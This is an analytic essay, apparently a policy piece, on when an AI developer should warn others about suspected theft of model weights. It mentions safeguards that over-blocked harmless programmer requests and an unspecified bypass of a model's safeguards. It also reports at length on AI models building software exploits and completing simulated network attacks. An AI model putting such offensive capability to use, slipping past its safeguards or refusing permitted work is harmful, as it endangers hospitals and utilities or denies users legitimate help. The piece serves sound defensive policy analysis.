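More reports can leave the government with less information, as the economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf" in money-laundering enforcement. As fines for failing to report rise, banks report weaker suspicions, until the government can no longer tell which ones the banks take seriously. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

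Suspected thefts of model weights are unlikely to reach anything like that volume. If a dozen developers each reported two suspicions a month, a government office would receive 288 reports a year, which a small team could read. The larger danger is a broad rule, backed by heavy fines, that also covers every software flaw and every model that misbehaves in testing. Requiring a probability in each report would help the office decide which to read first. The office should also tell developers which reports proved useful, so they can learn to write better ones.

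### Lost customers and falling shares

A false alarm about weights is likely to cost the developer some business, but the false alarm causes only part of that loss. If Tarn warned the public and then found that the weights had never left, its customers would still have learned that a stranger really had copied its best model onto a staging server, which Tarn might have had to disclose anyway. Tarn should therefore count only the extra customers it would lose by saying that the weights may have left.

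Investors can react to a false alarm within seconds. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1%, and recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House said the report was false. Tarn could not correct a false alarm so quickly, because it would have to wait for a cloud provider's billing records, whereas the president's spokesman could see that there had been no explosions.

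### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

Governments can take much longer than markets to reverse themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and, like Mythos Preview in April, was available only to selected organisations.

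The next day, the news site Semafor published *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti cited one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved, how it had gained access, or what the White House based its suspicion on. The suspicion concerned use of the model, and the report did not allege that anyone had stolen its weights.

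Later reports described an expansion of access to Mythos rather than a break-in. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post report that cited two anonymous White House officials. They said the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic had then added about 50 more without promptly telling it. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links with China. Financial News (2026) adds that Anthropic did not identify the new organisations for several days, and that officials then began to consider export controls.

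Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic had given SK Telecom access in early June and withdrew it when the White House asked. The company had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024, though its parent group has much larger interests there. SK Telecom denied any link to China.

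A different problem seems to have prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the order was based on Amazon's finding, which it considered minor because other public models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also blamed the safeguards and alleged that Anthropic had refused to fix them. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

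Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the safeguards or the export controls. Both accounts can be true, because officials may have lost trust in Anthropic during the dispute over SK Telecom and so reacted more strongly when Amazon's report arrived a few days later.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the suspicion about China, and Anthropic's account of the episode does not mention it.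 The forecasting site FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 20% that a China-linked entity had gained meaningful access, but that figure depends heavily on whether SK Telecom counts as China-linked.

Some of the harm fell on defenders. Herald Business reports that South Korea's internet security agency joined the Mythos programme on 2 June to look for software flaws and lost access to the model about ten days later. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order also gave other countries a reason not to rely on American AI. Even after Fable returned, Anthropic's new safeguards blocked more harmless requests from programmers than the old ones had.

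The episode shows how much a government may be willing to do before outsiders can see its evidence. It is an imperfect example of a false alarm, because Anthropic had not warned anyone of a theft and the main dispute concerned safeguards that someone really had bypassed. The same order would have been even less useful against a thief with his own copy of the weights. He could have kept using it, while hospitals and software maintainers lost the hosted model they might have used to find flaws in their systems before he did.

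According to The Washington Post, officials said they had lost trust in Anthropic partly because it was slow to tell them whom it had added. This suggests that another developer would be mistaken to conclude that it should tell the government as little as possible. If Tarn hid a suspicion and the government learned of it from a cloud provider, officials would have less reason to believe Tarn's estimate of the risk.

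### Making a false alarm cheaper

A confidential notice protects the developer's business and gives investors nothing to react to. Fewer organisations receive it, so a false alarm wastes less work. It can't prevent a government from overreacting, since a government agency is one of the first to hear. Tarn should therefore tell the agency which measures would reduce the danger and which would not, such as switching off its hosted model. Ideally, they would agree on this before an incident. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. No such scale seems to exist for suspected thefts of weights.

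Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked suspicion tends to be repeated without its caveats. Semafor attributed its claim to one person and listed what was unclear. Three days later, OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the government as having discovered "unauthorized access" by a South Korean telecoms company. According to the other accounts, Anthropic had authorised that access itself. Tarn should prepare a public statement that includes the probability of theft, in case its notice leaks. It should avoid naming another company as a suspect unless the recipients need the name to protect themselves.

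Explaining the evidence behind a warning is probably the best way to keep defenders willing to respond to the next one. A security team that knows about the hijacked session and the second cloud account can see why Tarn was worried, even if the billing records later show that the activity was innocent. The tornado studies did not test this, because the public rarely gets such an explanation.

Withdrawing a notice promptly saves the money defenders have not yet spent, which was $19 million of the $30 million in the earlier example. But if Tarn never finds grounds to withdraw its notice, as in the original story, only the end dates on its expensive requests will limit what defenders spend.

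## What late warnings cost

A developer can't undo a late warning the way it can withdraw a false alarm, because defenders have already lost days of warning. How much the lost time matters depends on what defenders would have done with it and on how long the stolen model can do things that freely available models can't.

### What defenders lose each day

The most valuable thing defenders lose is time to install security updates. When a software company publishes an update, attackers can compare the new version with the old one, work out which flaw the update fixes, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Developing an attack this way used to take experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could do it. Given the fixes for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks on eight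 of them, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Those fixes had reached users a median of 19 days after appearing in Firefox's public code.

The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, for about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster ways to distribute Microsoft's updates, typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the Firefox tests used only one component of the browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

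Still, a hospital that normally leaves updates for a month is in much more danger once someone hostile has such a model, and it won't know to hurry unless Tarn warns it. If the hospital could update most of its machines in a week, it would have them done by day 11 if warned on day 4, but not until day 26 if warned on day 19.

A late warning gives software makers less time to find and fix flaws. After Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for directing them. At April's pace of about 14 fixes a day, a maintainer who started two weeks late would leave about 200 more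 flaws unfixed, though a thief wouldn't find them all. Tarn could help by giving maintainers access to its hosted model when it warns them, so that they could search with the same tool as the thief.

A few days' delay matters less for biological screening, because turning a model's advice into a weapon would probably take weeks or months of laboratory work. But a company that makes DNA to order can't recall a dangerous order once it has shipped. Replacing passwords and access tokens is urgent if the intruder took any along with the weights. Defenders who are warned late can still find some earlier misuse. A hospital, for example, can search its old logs if it still has them.

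### How long the thief has an advantage

A thief's advantage lasts until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. Two organisations have measured how long that takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills and reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

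| Who measured it | Ability | Period or models | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

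The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

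AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. But those closed models came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI's American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, was significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent closed models. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary leading model, but the best one might keep its lead for longer.

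These lags run from the closed model's release, so the thief's advantage lasts longer if the model is newer, and longest if he stole it before release. If Tarn had released its model two months before the theft, the thief would have between two and five months left. By waiting from day 4 to day 19 to warn anyone, Tarn would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that time. If it waited until it closed the investigation on day 80, two months would already have passed. A thief who knew his advantage was temporary might also attack early, which would make the first weeks more valuable than the rest.

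Spies often go unnoticed for about four months, so the advantage may be nearly over before the developer suspects anything. Tarn spotted its intruder on the first night, so its defenders had more to lose from a slow warning.

### What the advantage is worth

AISI has tested what such a model can do. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

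AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation targeted industrial control equipment, which power and water companies depend on.

The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model started with access to them. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether it could successfully attack a well-defended one. Such a model, if stolen, may therefore be most dangerous to small hospitals and utilities. Under Tarn's graded scheme, they would hear on day 19, two weeks after the larger ones. Tarn should probably send them the requests that take little effort on day 4 as well.

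### Why the window closes, and what may delay its opening

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it improved the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had reported similar work by Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public. The two tests differed, so they don't show that the models are equally capable, but anyone can now download a model with some of the capabilities that a thief might once have had to steal.

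Once that happens, defenders are no safer, because many more people can attack them. But they need the same precautions whether or not anyone stole Tarn's model, so a warning about the theft adds little. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking ability fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly.

The thief may also need time to get the model running. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so he would need 15 of them just to hold Tarn's 2-terabyte model, and some more to run it. He would also have to write software for an unfamiliar design. A spy agency probably has the chips already and a criminal could rent them, although attacking thousands of organisations at once would take many more.

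If this took him three weeks, even a warning on day 19 would arrive before the first attack. Taking that long would also shorten his advantage, because open models would keep improving while he worked. But Tarn can't see how far he has got, and assuming he is slow would be reckless.

### DigiNotar, 2011

No developer seems to have published an account of a late warning about stolen weights. The closest cases involve companies that other organisations relied on to verify identities online, so a theft from the supplier exposed its customers. These cases are well known because the suppliers were criticised. Suppliers that wait and then find nothing wrong rarely make the news, so we can't tell from these cases how often waiting does harm.

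DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which prove to a web browser that it has reached, for example, the real Google. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report on the break-in by the security firm Fox-IT, an intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued his first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered false certificates during a routine check on 19 July. Figures in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), indicate that it had revoked 332 of them by 27 July. On 28 July it learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked whether one of the certificates was still valid.

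By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. It had some reason to, since an outside audit had concluded that it had revoked every false certificate, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement from its parent company, VASCO. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. From 4 August an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, and may have captured their email and passwords. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from his browser, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that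 VASCO had expected minimal damage to that part of the business. But a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

DigiNotar's records did not justify its confidence, because the intruder had controlled the machines that kept the logs and had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. The missed certificate's serial number did not appear in the records. On 28 July, DigiNotar could have announced that it had revoked every false certificate it could find, that there might be others, and that someone in Iran had tried one. Browser makers would then have had a week before the mass interception began.

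Even with an earlier warning, browser makers might have hesitated to block DigiNotar's certificates, which Dutch government websites relied on, over fraudulent ones that nobody could show existed. DigiNotar could also have prevented some of the harm without warning anyone. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it set its checking service to reject any certificate missing from its records, which it could have done in July.

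What DigiNotar knew about Google is also uncertain. Prins's interim report says DigiNotar found and revoked a Google certificate on 29 July, but the final report's timeline doesn't mention this. If the interim report is right, DigiNotar had a strong hint about whom to warn.

### RSA, 2011

RSA, an American security company, warned its customers much sooner. It sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute or so. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. Someone with a customer's seeds could predict the codes but would usually also need the user's PIN to log in.

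On 17 March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, published an open letter about a recent attack. He wrote that the intruders had taken information about SecurID that could "reduce the effectiveness of a current two-factor authentication implementation", but that he was confident this information did not enable a successful direct attack on customers. He didn't say whether the intruders had the seeds. RSA advised customers to take general precautions, such as enforcing strong PINs and watching for deceptive emails, and argued that more detail would help attackers.

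In May the defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network, which it said it had stopped before losing any customer or employee data. RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information taken from RSA in March, and four days later it offered to replace many customers' tokens. RSA's parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million for the response.

RSA may have had much better evidence in March than its letter suggested. One of its analysts, Todd Leetham, told Wired in 2021 that he had traced the stolen seeds to a rented server and tried to delete them, but the file had just gone. Tarn never traced its thief that far.

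If RSA had written that the intruders had probably taken the seeds, customers with the most valuable secrets could have asked for new tokens in March or stopped relying on the codes alone. Instead, they had to guess during the 81 days between RSA's two letters. RSA could have shared this estimate in confidence with the most exposed customers, which would have addressed much of its concern about helping attackers.

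RSA could not have replaced all of its tokens quickly, because tens of millions were in use. Immediate replacement was therefore a less obvious choice than it seems after the attack on Lockheed, since many customers would have spent weeks knowing that their tokens were weak. The vague letter may also have helped by making security teams more watchful. Lockheed caught the attack, though it might have done so without the letter.

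### Okta, 2022

Okta runs the login systems of thousands of organisations. By its own account, on 20 January 2022 it received an alert that someone had tried to add a new login method to the account of a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor. Okta suspended the account within about 70 minutes and shared its clues with Sitel the next day. Sitel hired investigators, who finished their report on 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March but had told customers nothing by 22 March, when a hacking group called Lapsus$ posted screenshots from the intrusion.

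Okta then announced that the intruders might have reached the data of up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, because Sitel's staff had accessed that many customers' accounts during the five days the intruders were in Sitel's network. In April, Okta reported that the intruders had controlled the engineer's computer for only 25 minutes and had viewed two customers' accounts. They had not managed to change any settings or reset any passwords.

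In January, Okta could have sent customers a short notice saying that someone had tried to take over a contractor's account, that Okta didn't know what the attacker had seen, and that customers should check for unexpected password resets. Checking would have taken them little work. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw the screenshots in March, it searched months of records for employees whose login details had changed and made all 144 of them reset their passwords. In January, it would have had to search only a few days of records.

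Okta's silence did defenders little harm in this case. Even if it had warned the right 366 customers in January, 364 of them would have checked their accounts needlessly, though Okta couldn't have known that at the time. It later admitted that it should have pressed Sitel harder and acted faster on the summary. Like Tarn with its cloud provider, Okta needed a deadline for deciding whether to warn customers, even if Sitel hadn't answered.

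### Okta, 2023

The next year, customers had to warn Okta about a breach. Okta's support staff often asked customers with technical trouble to upload recordings of their browser activity. These files could contain session tokens, which let anyone who holds them take over a logged-in session without a password. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files from 134 customers. The intruder used stolen tokens to take over the sessions of five of them.

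The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and the security company BeyondTrust did the same on 2 October. Okta searched its logs for 14 days without finding the intruder's downloads. It looked for the entries created when someone opens a file through a support case, but the intruder had gone straight to the list of files, which created a different kind of entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta used it to find him by 16 October, shut him out the next day, and confirmed the breach to BeyondTrust on 19 October.

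On 18 October Cloudflare caught an intruder using a token from a file it had sent to Okta. Okta could have written to customers on 3 October to say that two companies had reported suspicious logins and that it had found no breach so far. It could have advised them to cancel any tokens in files they had uploaded and to remove tokens from future files. Either step might have prevented the attack on Cloudflare, and both would have taken most customers very little time.

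A supplier with thousands of customers receives many reports of suspicious logins, and the cause is often malware on the customer's own computer. On 29 September, Okta had one such report and a reasonable innocent explanation. By 2 October it had two, both from security companies that had recently sent it files, so a coincidence was much less likely. That was probably enough for a suspicion-level notice, even though Okta had still found nothing in its own logs.

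Even after they were warned, customers had trouble responding fully. Cloudflare had thousands of credentials to replace after the breach and missed four that it wrongly believed were unused. In November an attacker used them to get into its internal documentation and source code.
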